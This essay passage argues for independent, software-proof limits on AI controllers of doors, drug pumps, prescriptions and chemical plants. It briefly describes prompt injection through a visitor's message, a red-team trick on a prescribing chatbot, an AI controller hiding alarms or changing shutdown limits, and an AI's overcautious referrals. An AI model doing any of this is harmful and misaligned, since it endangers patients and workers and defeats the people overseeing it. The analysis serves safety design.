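In June 2025, Ford recalled 197,432 Mustang Mach-E cars. The inside handles worked mechanically, so an adult could get out even when the small 12-volt battery was flat. But if the doors were locked when the battery ran down, they stayed locked after the driver got out and shut the door, leaving a child in the back seat out of reach. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V404* (2025) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car-safety regulator, Ford said it knew of such reports about six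 cars and of no injuries.

Ford had moved to close its inquiry in February, reasoning that occupants could get out and that owners could restore power through leads near the headlamp. It reopened the inquiry in May after finding that owners had struggled to do this or had broken a window first. The remedy is new software that keeps the latches powered for 12 minutes after the driver switches off the car. This makes the door fail-operational for a short time, but the latches still need power.

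Tesla's 2021 Model Y had a similar problem. When NHTSA opened its investigation in September 2025, it had nine reports of doors that would not open from outside, several from parents with a child in the back seat. In four cases, people broke a window. None of the reports mentioned a low-battery warning. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) explains that the investigation focused on the outside handles because the doors could be opened manually from inside but not from outside. By late October NHTSA had 16 reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25010-01* (2025), a letter that asked Tesla how it had planned to free trapped occupants.

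Passengers may also be unable to find the release. In November 2024, three young people died in a Tesla Cybertruck that caught fire after a crash in Piedmont, California. A friend who had been following could not open the doors, so the friend broke a front window with a branch and pulled out a fourth occupant. To open a rear door without power, a passenger has to lift a rubber mat at the bottom of the door pocket and pull the cable underneath (The Spokesman-Review, *A friend tried to save them from a burning Cybertruck in California*, 2026). Police attributed the crash to speed, alcohol and drugs. One family has sued, claiming that the door design caused their son's death, but no court has yet ruled on that claim.

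In July 2026, NHTSA rejected an owner's petition to investigate about 179,000 Model 3 cars from 2022, after finding one matching complaint, which was about the petitioner's own car. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the front doors have an unlabelled manual release lever near the window switches, and the back doors have no mechanical release. The owner's manual tells drivers to use the lever only when the car has no power or if otherwise necessary, so few people will have practised with it before they need it.

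No rule prohibited any of this. The federal standard for car doors exists to keep people from being thrown out in a crash, so it covers doors that open when they should stay shut, but not where a mechanical release sits or how the maker labels it. NHTSA granted a separate petition to consider a new standard. A few days later it clarified that it would start with research and had not committed to a rule, according to The Drive's *Bad door handles are trapping people in cars* (2026). Sponsors of a bill in Congress that would go further cite 15 deaths linked to door access, according to Electrek's *NHTSA denies Tesla door-release defect petition, opens new door rules* (2026).

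China has moved faster. From January 2027, new models must have a mechanical release both inside and outside, and already approved models must comply by January 2029, according to *China recalls 4.3 million cars over hidden door handles* (2026). On 21 August 2026, Tesla and eight other makers announced a recall of about 4.3 million cars there. Huang (2026) reports in *Tesla, Eight Other Carmakers Issue China’s Largest NEV Recall* that the inside releases were hard to find because they were similar in colour to the trim around them.

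The recall remedies are warning labels and, for most makers, software. Tesla's update lowers the windows automatically after a collision, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla and others begin record vehicle recall in China* (2026). A label will help someone who can see it. The window update may help too, but only if the car still has power after the crash, and loss of power was the reason for the recall. A mechanical release on the outside would work without power. A United Nations body is drafting a standard that would require doors to open from inside and outside with the electricity cut off, according to Reuters' *Door handles behind China’s record auto recall* (2026).

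### A way out that no software can veto

A person inside must therefore be able to get out using a mechanical release that no software can block. The car cases show that every door on the way out needs this release, and that a frightened stranger must be able to find it in the dark. It should preferably be the handle people use every day. Small children and unconscious people cannot use any handle, so rescuers need a way in from outside that also works without power.

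The rule is easy to meet at most doors, because a lever and a latch already satisfy it. It also allows a hospital to lock its doors against people outside during an armed attack, as long as everyone inside can still leave.

The psychiatric ward is a harder case because patients on a secure ward can't be allowed to open the doors whenever they want. Some would be in serious danger outside, and the hospital has a duty to protect them. The rule can therefore apply only in a weaker form, with staff controlling the mechanical release. Each staff member on duty carries a key that works whatever the software is doing, and enough staff are on duty to reach every locked door in a fire. A magnet can't be the only lock unless the key cuts its current directly.

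The weaker form relies on staff, who may be at the far end of the ward, instead of a handle that always works. An AI system that allowed the hospital to cut night staff would therefore remove the protection even if it never controlled a lock. Visitors and voluntary patients are also behind the door. If they agreed to a locked ward at all, it was on the understanding that somebody would let them out.

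In the containment laboratory, the rule conflicts with a duty to people outside. Such laboratories often have an airlock, two doors with an interlock that allows only one to open at a time. If the interlock's electronics fail with both doors locked, the researcher is trapped in the airlock or the laboratory. Mechanical releases would free her, but she could then open both doors at once or leave with the pathogen on her clothes. If the disease spreads easily, freeing her could endanger more people than it saves, so someone trying to minimize total harm would keep the door shut.

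That argument depends on the door being the only thing that keeps the pathogen in. In a well-designed laboratory, fans draw air inwards even while a door is open, which is why they need to be fail-operational. An alarm can sound when someone uses the release, and staff can meet her outside, decontaminate her and isolate her. These measures are imperfect, but each reduces the risk to outsiders without leaving anyone to die behind a locked door. A locked door also gives poor protection if a fire is burning through the wall beside it. The rule should therefore apply here in full, and the laboratory needs better fans and a practised plan for people who leave contaminated.

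### What is left for an AI system to decide

Once people can leave without the software having to unlock the door, an AI system can usefully monitor doors and alert staff. It could detect that a fire door has been propped open for an hour, or that the same badge has opened doors at two sites ten minutes apart. When a delayed lock starts its countdown, it could direct the nearest nurse to that door.

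Security specialists favour roughly this role. In *AI agents in physical security*, Evgeny Goncharov of Kaspersky and Martin Zugec of Bitdefender recommend using AI to find faulty or exposed devices and suggest fixes, with a person making the decision. Both work for companies that sell security products, though their advice is more cautious than a sales pitch. In the article's example, an AI system that defends a network may isolate a device that seems to have been hacked. This is often the right response for an office computer, but isolating a door controller could stop the door from working.

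An operator who wants the AI to act on its own can give it authority in only one direction, toward locking or toward unlocking, depending on the door. At a fire exit with a delayed lock, the AI could release the lock early but never extend the delay. At the laboratory, it could refuse entry when the fans fail, since that keeps people away from a hazard without locking anyone in. On the psychiatric ward, the worst command it could give is to unlock everything at night, so it should have no power to unlock and could only alert staff.

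Refusing entry can also cause harm. A resuscitation team may need to reach a patient behind a door that an AI has locked, so the team needs a key. An AI that reads visitors' messages may also follow an instruction planted in one and admit an impostor, which is tolerable at an office entrance but not at a medicine store. At the store, the AI should not unlock the door on its own or be able to disable the nurse's key. Once the door is open, the lock can do little to protect patients, because the harm depends on which drugs a person can take and how much of each.

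## Limiting the worst available command: medicines and doses

The harm a drug can do depends on the dose as well as the choice of drug, and a designer can limit both without knowing whether the controller acts in good faith. Bounded authority means that something outside the controller fixes the most harm it can do. For a pump, the largest dose that can reach the patient before anyone intervenes is

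*D* = *r* × *T*

where *r* is the pump's maximum rate and *T* is the longest time before somebody stops it.

People with type 1 diabetes need a constant supply of insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, but too much can kill them. Suppose a hospital pump holds 300 units and a nurse checks it every 3 hours. If the pump cannot exceed 2 units an hour, a controller that misbehaves from the moment she leaves can deliver at most 6 units before she returns. Without the cap, a pump capable of 2 units a minute would empty the reservoir in two and a half hours, delivering about a week's supply for an adult who uses 40 units a day.

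A limit of 6 units is far safer than 300, but it may not be safe enough. Suppose the patient needs 1 unit an hour and each surplus unit lowers blood sugar by 2.5 millimoles per litre (people differ widely in this). Three hours at the cap of 2 units an hour would deliver 3 units too many and lower blood sugar by about 7.5, when a healthy level before a meal is about 4 to 7. The body would counteract part of the fall, but a sleeping patient could still lose consciousness. If the doctors will accept a surplus of at most 1 unit, the nurse has to check every hour. They could instead keep the 3-hour checks and lower the cap to 1⅓ units an hour, which would leave less insulin available after a meal.

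The cap also has to apply to the total dose. An agent limited to 2 units per command can send twenty commands, so the pump itself should count what it has delivered over the past few hours, using a counter the controller can't reset. A cruder limit is to put less in the reservoir. If a nurse loads 40 units instead of 300, the pump can deliver at most a day's supply before it is refilled, but she will have to refill it more often, and each refill is another chance for a mistake.

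### When the worst command is zero

A maximum rate does not protect against a controller that delivers too little. Insulin pumps deliver fast-acting insulin, which leaves little reserve in the body, so a wearer whose pump stops can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within hours. A patient in intensive care who depends on noradrenaline to maintain blood pressure may be in danger within minutes if the infusion stops.

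Setting a minimum delivery rate to prevent under-dosing would be dangerous for insulin, because stopping delivery is the correct response when blood sugar is falling too far. Protection against under-dosing therefore has to come from limits on how long delivery may stay low, an alarm that doesn't depend on the controller, and another way to give the drug, such as an insulin pen in the wearer's bag or a second pump beside the bed. The supply needs to be fail-operational, meaning that it continues after a fault, like the fans in an isolation room.

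Stopping some drugs leaves the patient close to a safe state. Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys machine gave the sedative propofol during bowel and stomach examinations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2013, and the company withdrew it in 2016 after poor sales. The machine could reduce or stop the drug by itself when the patient's breathing or oxygen level faltered, but a clinician decided on any increase. This arrangement suited propofol because a patient who wakes early is uncomfortable but breathing. It would not suit insulin or noradrenaline, which can be dangerous to reduce or stop.

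### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and three died of their injuries. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam with about a hundred times the current at a metal target that a turntable moved into place. The worst available command was to fire this stronger beam without the target in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. (An interlock blocks a dangerous action unless a stated condition holds, here that the turntable is in the right position.) AECL left many of these protections out of the Therac-25 and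 relied on software to do the same checks.

In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. She made the correction within the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets, and the software missed changes made during that time. The machine fired, stopped and showed "Malfunction 54", a message that her manual did not explain. The strong beam had overwhelmed the dose sensors, so the display indicated that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units due. She pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The patient, who should have received 180 rads, received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 and died five months later.

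The Therac-20 contained the same software error that killed patients treated with the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, a physicist found that students who entered settings in an unusual order kept blowing the Therac-20's fuses. Its hardware had been stopping the beam, so the error was only a nuisance.

In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL had estimated a one in 100 billion chance that the computer would select the wrong energy. Leveson and Turner found no justification for that number. After the company corrected the editing error, a different software error caused the last overdose. The software checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero, but the counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, so the software skipped the check. The final repair plan added a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam after a single pulse.

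No AI was involved, and one programmer wrote most of the code with little documentation, so the case is weak evidence of how often modern software fails. It is much stronger evidence for keeping interlocks, because two machines had the same error and only the one without the hardware protection gave overdoses.

### Soft and hard limits on infusion pumps

Hospital infusion pumps deliver drugs into a vein at a rate that a nurse sets. Many contain a drug library, a list of permitted doses written by the hospital's pharmacists. If the nurse enters a dose above a soft limit, the pump displays a warning that she can override. Above a hard limit, the pump will not start until she enters a lower dose. For example, with a soft limit of 12 ml an hour and a hard limit of 20, she could confirm 15, but the pump would not start if she typed 100 instead of 10.

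Soft limits are necessary because some patients need unusual doses, but they are weak protection against an AI controller. A nurse may pause at the warning and recheck the order, whereas software with permission to confirm warnings can confirm every one. Only the hard limit therefore caps the dose an AI system can order.

Even a hard limit applies only if the pump is set to the drug it is giving. Rothschild, Keohane and colleagues tested pumps with drug libraries on heart surgery patients in *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety in critically ill patients* (2005), and found no measurable fall in serious medication errors. Nurses had bypassed the library for about a quarter of infusions. Many newer pumps receive the drug's name from the patient's record, which makes bypassing less likely, but staff still have a reason to bypass limits that are set too tightly.

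Hospitals also need to update the drug library, often over a network. In 2015 the FDA advised hospitals to stop using Hospira's Symbiq pump because an intruder on the hospital network could take control of it and change the dose. The agency knew of no case where this had happened. An AI system that sets infusion rates should not have permission to edit the library, because it could then change the hard limits on its own commands.

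### The override at Vanderbilt

An automated medicine cabinet normally opens a drawer only for drugs that a pharmacist has reviewed for that patient. The override function skips this review, because a patient who has stopped breathing can't wait for it.

On 26 December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville went to get Versed, a sedative, for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. She typed "VE" into the cabinet's search. The cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam, so Versed did not appear. She used the override, searched again and took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Nobody was monitoring Murphey after the injection, and she died the next day.

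The nurse missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap, and a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022. But the cabinet had also made the mistake easy. Its override was meant for emergencies, yet staff had come to use it routinely. Kaiser Health News reported that they had used at least 20 overrides for Murphey in three days, while the hospital was having trouble with a new records system.

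With the override, the worst command available at the cabinet was to release the most dangerous drug on the override list. A hospital can shorten that list and keep paralysing drugs in sealed emergency kits. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, also recommends that cabinets require at least five letters of a drug's name, and "VERSE" would not have brought up vecuronium. These changes reduce risk but add seconds in a real emergency, so hospitals have to choose the list carefully. An AI system that manages the cabinet doesn't need an override, because the nurse at the drawer can use it.

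### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

Automated insulin delivery is the best evidence that a machine can safely choose doses without anyone approving each one. A sensor under the skin estimates blood sugar every few minutes, an algorithm calculates how much insulin to give, and a pump delivers it. Most systems are hybrids in which the wearer still has to tell the system about meals. At night the wearer is asleep, so the system often runs unsupervised in the sense used here.

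In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues assigned 112 people to a closed-loop insulin system and 56 to a pump and sensor without automatic control. The first group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% of the day, while the second group's stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was about 2.6 hours a day. The closed-loop group also spent slightly less time with low blood sugar, so the improvement did not come from simply giving more insulin.

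Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar. One person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis after the insulin tubing failed. The algorithm can command more insulin but can't deliver it through a blocked tube, so wearers need the alarm and the spare insulin pen. The trial was also too small to measure very rare failures.

The systems limit both high and low insulin delivery. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in 2016 as the first hybrid system, could stay at its maximum automatic rate for no more than four hours and at its minimum for no more than two and a half. It then prompted the wearer to check the sensor and switched to a fixed "safe basal" rate for up to 90 minutes. If the problem remained, it returned to the rates the wearer and doctor had programmed. This is a fallback mode, a simpler way of working that takes over when the system can no longer rely on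 its measurements. A long spell at either extreme suggests that the sensor is wrong or the insulin isn't arriving, so the time limits protect against under-dosing as well as overdosing.

In 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a phone app that crashed and restarted repeatedly, which drained the insulin pump's battery. The FDA listed 224 injuries and no deaths. Insulet recalled a phone app in 2023 because it could ignore a decimal point typed first, turning a dose of .5 units into 5. A maximum dose set in the pump limits the harm from such an error. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors gave falsely low readings, which it linked to seven deaths and 736 serious injuries worldwide. An automated pump acting on such a reading would withhold insulin. However, many people use these sensors without an automated pump, so the figures don't measure failures of automatic control.

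The argument therefore has to allow an exception for automated insulin delivery. Most of these algorithms follow a fixed mathematical model, take in numbers and do one job, so the exception does not justify giving a general-purpose agent control of a pump. The makers of these insulin systems have also run controlled trials and built in limits that work while the wearer sleeps, which is much of what a safety case requires.

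### What the FDA asks of closed-loop devices

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the patient's body and adjust treatment automatically, such as a machine that changes a drug's infusion rate to keep blood pressure steady. The guidance is nonbinding, so manufacturers can propose other ways to show that a device is safe.

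Under the guidance, manufacturers should define the conditions in which the controller may run and the fallback mode that takes over outside them. They should also show that the sensor is reliable enough to guide treatment, and analyse how the system behaves when readings are late, wrong or missing. They have to allow for differences between patients, because a dose that barely affects one person may be too much for another. The same patient can also respond differently after losing blood.

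Manufacturers may use simulated patients for part of this testing, but they must justify the simulation for that purpose. The FDA also asks for evidence that clinicians can tell what the device is doing and take over when it returns control to them. A doctor who has watched a machine maintain blood pressure for six hours may have lost track of how much of the drug that required.

An insulin algorithm can meet these requirements because it has few inputs and its outputs stay within a set range. A manufacturer would find it much harder to show how an LLM agent responds to every disturbance, because a disturbance can be a sentence in the patient's notes. Du and Chan's layered design would make this easier if the agent's targets had fixed limits and the conventional controller met the guidance by itself.

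### Utah's prescription renewals

Language models have so far come closer to controlling prescriptions than to controlling drug pumps. In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic while the company follows the terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Both sides signed the terms in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

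A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. It may then authorise a pharmacist to supply the same drug for another 30, 60 or 90 days. It isn't allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid, and it can renew only drugs on a list that began with 192 entries. The company also left out all injectable drugs, as co-founder Matt Pavelle explains in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so the system can't renew insulin.

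These terms limit the AI's authority as the pump's cap does. The old prescription fixes the daily dose, and one renewal can cover at most 90 days. The worst available command is to renew a drug that has become harmful since a doctor prescribed it. For example, lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on the list, can injure a foetus, and a woman may have become pregnant since her last appointment. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) raised this kind of concern when they asked the state to suspend the pilot. They wrote that each renewal needs a fresh clinical judgement and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board had learned of the pilot only after it was live.

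The state refused, and according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot was already operating at the normal standard of care. That answers the objection only for the first phase. Under the agreement, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before they go out, the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then a monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals. If the AI made the same mistake for ten patients in one month, a 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about 65%. By the time of the review, some of those patients could have been taking the wrong drug for weeks.

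Results from the first five months are encouraging but limited. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time. In the rest, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. The figure rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician approved it. Even by that generous count, neither physician endorsed 3% of the recommended renewals on the information available. The AI sent the other 28% of cases to a physician, who considered the referral overcautious in 31% of them. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, notes that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other and that an independent evaluation has begun.

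Overcaution is welcome in a new system, but failing to renew a drug can also do harm. Someone who runs out of apixaban, an anticoagulant on the list, has a higher risk of stroke. The system protects against this by sending medically doubtful cases to a physician. But if it can't match the patient to the prescription, the agreement provides only for a polite refusal and the email address of technical support.

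In testing, the security company Mindgard got Doctronic's public chatbot, not the Utah renewal tool, to produce unsafe medical advice, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). Pavelle replied that such text "doesn’t authorize a prescription" and that controlled substances stay excluded whatever appears in a conversation (MedCity News, 2026). This is the right kind of defence because it relies on a limit outside the language model, but its strength depends on how the company built that limit. If ordinary software copies the drug and dose from the pharmacy record, no conversation can alter them. If the language model writes them into the order, the ban on changing doses is only an instruction to the model. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, confirms hard stops for controlled substances.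 It recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months, during which a physician approved every request.

In August 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase, but Utah had gone further with other companies. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a second renewal service, August AI, and an app from Nolla Health that can issue first-time prescriptions for acne. Nolla's app can choose among only eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 afterwards and at least 10% after that. To advance to the next stage, the AI must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no patient who should not have the drug. Even if it missed none in 100 patients,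 its true miss rate could still be about 3%. Nolla's AI makes a bigger decision than Doctronic's, but its worst available command is probably milder, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

Utah can waive only its own rules. The FDA oversees AI that counts as a medical device, and some experts think Doctronic's system qualifies, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

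### Moving a dose and authorising one

| System | What its command does | What comes between the command and the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Delivers radiation | Nothing |
| Infusion pump | Delivers a drug at the rate a nurse sets | Hard limits, if the nurse uses the drug library |
| Automated insulin delivery | Delivers insulin at a rate the algorithm chooses | Limits on rate and time; the wearer, when awake |
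| Medicine cabinet | Releases a drug | The nurse who gives it |
| Doctronic, August AI | Authorises more of an existing drug | A pharmacist and the patient, plus a physician in the first phase |
| Nolla Health | Authorises a new acne treatment | The same |

The first three systems move a physical dose. The cabinet moves the drug but leaves the dose to a nurse. In the Utah pilots the AI moves nothing, and a pharmacist who doubts a Doctronic renewal can refer it to a physician. This safeguard is real but limited, because the pharmacist may know less about the patient than the AI does. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also examines whether renewals should require access to the patient's health record.

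The boundary between authorising and moving can shift without any change to the AI. In some hospitals, the records system already sends a doctor's order to the infusion pump, and a nurse confirms it at the bedside. If an AI wrote the order and the hospital dropped the nurse's confirmation to save time, the AI's order would be enough to deliver the dose. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford University warns of a similar "scope creep", in which vendors change a tool after its approval with less scrutiny than it first received. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs once its system has proved safe. The 90-day limit and the ban on dose changes would still apply, but a mistaken renewal could do more harm with insulin than with an antihistamine, so a good record with tablets would not be enough to justify adding injectables.

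## Protection the controller cannot reach: industrial plants

Keeping an AI system out of an infusion pump's drug library applies the argument's fourth premise. This premise holds that a safeguard the controller can influence does not count as a safeguard against it. Chemical plants are a good place to test the premise because their engineers have followed a similar rule for decades, since ordinary controllers fail too, and have quantified what a plant loses when it breaks the rule.

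### One reactor and its layers

Suppose a plant makes a chemical in a steel reactor. The reaction gives off heat, and a pump circulates cooling water around the reactor to carry it away. A hotter mixture reacts faster and releases more heat, so if the cooling stops, the temperature can climb faster and faster until the reactor bursts.

The ordinary control system works to prevent this. It reads the temperature, adjusts the cooling valve and the flow of raw material, and starts a spare pump if the first one stops. If the temperature keeps rising, an alarm sounds in the control room and an operator can stop the flow of raw material by hand. At a higher, fixed temperature, the safety instrumented system closes the feed valve automatically. The last protection is a relief valve on top of the vessel, which a spring holds shut until the pressure inside pushes it open. The contents then escape through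 a pipe to a safe place instead of through a split in the wall.

Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017), a set of training slides, puts process design below all these layers and emergency response above them. An example of safer process design is a smaller reactor, which holds less material that could explode.

In a safety instrumented system, a logic solver (a computer or set of relays) compares sensor readings with fixed limits and operates the final elements, such as shutdown valves, that act on the plant. Engineers usually make the system fail-safe. A feed valve, for example, stays open only while the system supplies it with power or compressed air, so it closes if a cable is cut.

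A safeguard is an independent protection layer if it works whether or not the controller and the other safeguards have failed. Whether the reactor's layers are independent depends on which sensors, valves, wires and computers they share, not on whether an engineer lists them separately.

### Safety integrity levels

The international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, grades each safety function by its safety integrity level, or SIL. *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) gives the ranges for each level. The SIL of a function that acts less than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, depends on the chance that it fails when needed. The SIL of a function in frequent or constant use depends on how often it fails dangerously.

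| Level | Emergency function: fails when needed | Constant function: one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 time in 10 to 1 in 100 | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

A single controller would have to run for 342 years without failure to demonstrate the target of one dangerous failure in a million hours. That target is only the boundary between the two lowest safety integrity levels, and the standard does not allow an ordinary control system to claim even the lowest, SIL 1.

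An emergency function reaches its level partly through testing, because a stuck shutdown valve shows no symptoms until somebody tries to close it. If the function fails once in *M* years on average and staff test it every *T* years, a hidden fault lasts for about half the interval between tests. The chance that the function fails when needed is therefore roughly

*p* = *T* / (2*M*)

If equipment fails once in 50 years and is tested every year, *p* is 1 in 100. Testing the same equipment every five years raises *p* to 1 in 20.

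Most functions need no safety integrity level (SIL). On a fairly typical offshore gas platform, Foord and colleagues counted 300 functions, of which 281 needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2. If an analysis calls for SIL 3 or 4, they advise engineers to ask whether the plant relies too heavily on its shutdown system and needs a different design.

### When the controller starts the accident

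Engineers combine the layers in a layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often something goes wrong, then multiply by the chance that each layer fails to stop it. Suppose the reactor's cooling pump fails once in ten years. The ordinary control system fails to cope 1 time in 10, the operator fails to respond to the alarm 1 time in 10, and the shutdown system fails 1 time in 100. Leaving out the relief valve for now, the accident rate is

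1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per year

or one accident in 100,000 years.

Now suppose an AI system runs the ordinary controls and starts the same event equally often, by closing the cooling valve when it should be open. The control system will not correct the command, because the AI is the part of it that decides what to correct. If the AI also sorts hundreds of signals so that the alarm display shows operators only the important ones, they may see a normal temperature or no alarm. The shutdown system is then the only remaining protection, and the AI can remove that too if it can change the system's temperature limit.

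| What starts the event, once in ten years | Ordinary control fails | Alarm response fails | Shutdown fails | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cooling pump | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 years |
| An AI controller that also feeds the alarm display | Always | Always | 1 in 100 | 1,000 years |
| The same AI, if it can also alter the shutdown system | Always | Always | Always | 10 years |

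A company with 100 such reactors would have an accident every 1,000 years in the first case, every ten years in the second and ten times a year in the third. The equipment is the same in all three cases. The multiplication is valid only while the layers are independent, and the AI's access to them makes them fail together.

When a controller's own failure causes a hazard, analysts normally don't count the protection layers that the controller provides. Foord and colleagues analysed a gas compressor that could explode if the pressure rose too high. Where a closed valve downstream caused the high pressure, they assumed that the control system would fail to respond 1 time in 10. Where the control system itself was the cause, they gave it no credit and wrote "No protection as BPCS failed" in their table (BPCS means basic process control system). They gave the operator no credit in either case,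 because there was no time to act. Even after allowing for the low chance of a spark and the few minutes a day that anybody spent in the building, they needed a shutdown function that failed less than about 1 time in 1,400, which is SIL 3.

British regulators and industry took a similar position in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, published in 2009. If the control system starts the event, the simplest approach is not to count any other layer that operates through it as protection. For example, an alarm from a tank gauge does not protect against the failure of that gauge. Similarly, if an operator's mistake starts the event, the most cautious approach is not to count that operator's response to the alarm that follows.

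This is harsh, as the guidance acknowledges, and it lets analysts claim some credit if they can show enough independence. An AI that closes the wrong valve by accident might well leave the alarms and the shutdown system alone. If *q* is the share of events in which the AI also disables the shutdown, the accident rate becomes

1/10 × (*q* + (1 − *q*)/100) per year

If *q* is 1 in 100, the plant has an accident about every 500 years instead of every 1,000. If *q* is 1 in 10, it has one about every 92 years. A designer who cannot assume the AI is acting in good faith has no sound way to estimate *q*, but can bring it close to zero by removing the AI's access.

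Keeping the AI away from the shutdown system reduces accidents more than making the AI ten times more reliable, which would also be much harder to demonstrate. Suppose a good AI starts the event once in 100 years, less often than a pump fails. The plant then has an accident every 100 years if the AI can reach the shutdown system, but every 10,000 years if it can't, which may be acceptable.

### Dependence that nobody counted

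Even without AI, safety analyses often get independence wrong, and a layer that is independent can still fail. In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot north of London overflowed, and the vapour exploded and injured 43 people. The tank's gauge had stuck, so the operators' screen showed a constant level as the tank filled. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. The switch was independent of the gauge, but an independent layer protects a plant only if somebody makes sure that it works.

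Investigators recommended automatic overfill protection that is "physically and electrically separate and independent from the tank gauging system", as quoted by UKOPA (2008), the association of British pipeline operators. Companies then had to calculate how reliable this protection needed to be. In *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined seven of the resulting studies in detail for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Some studies treated links between the initial fault and the protection layers inconsistently. Some split an event into several steps and multiplied their probabilities as if the steps were independent, which could make the event look unrealistically rare. Most of the consultants who wrote the studies nonetheless recommended high-integrity protection, which the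 reviewers thought sensible given these weaknesses.

Even a few shared causes of failure can make two layers of protection much less reliable together. Suppose the reactor's alarm fails 1 time in 10 and its shutdown system fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both layers fail 1 time in 1,000. Now suppose that one in ten shutdown failures has a cause that also disables the alarm, such as a blocked tube that feeds both sensors. Those shared causes alone disable both layers 1 time in 1,000, and the remaining shutdown failures coincide with an alarm failure almost as often. The accident rate nearly doubles, though each layer on its own is as reliable as before.

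HSE (2016) also warns that layer of protection analysis is not well suited to complex systems, because it assumes that layers fail independently. An AI system that reads every sensor, writes to every controller and drafts the operators' messages creates more links between layers than a stuck gauge does. The figure of one accident in 1,000 years is therefore best read as an illustration of how much protection is lost, not as a prediction for a real plant.

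### Triton

In 2017, attackers showed that a safety system can consist of separate equipment and still not be independent. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how they used malware called Triton against a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in June and August. Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* places the plant in Saudi Arabia. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

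The attackers moved from the office network to the plant's operational technology, and from there to the safety system. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the security company FireEye found they had gained remote access to the workstation engineers use to program the safety controllers. The Triton malware then changed the controllers' working memory, which gave the attackers complete remote control of the shutdown system. They could have stopped it from acting if the plant became dangerous.

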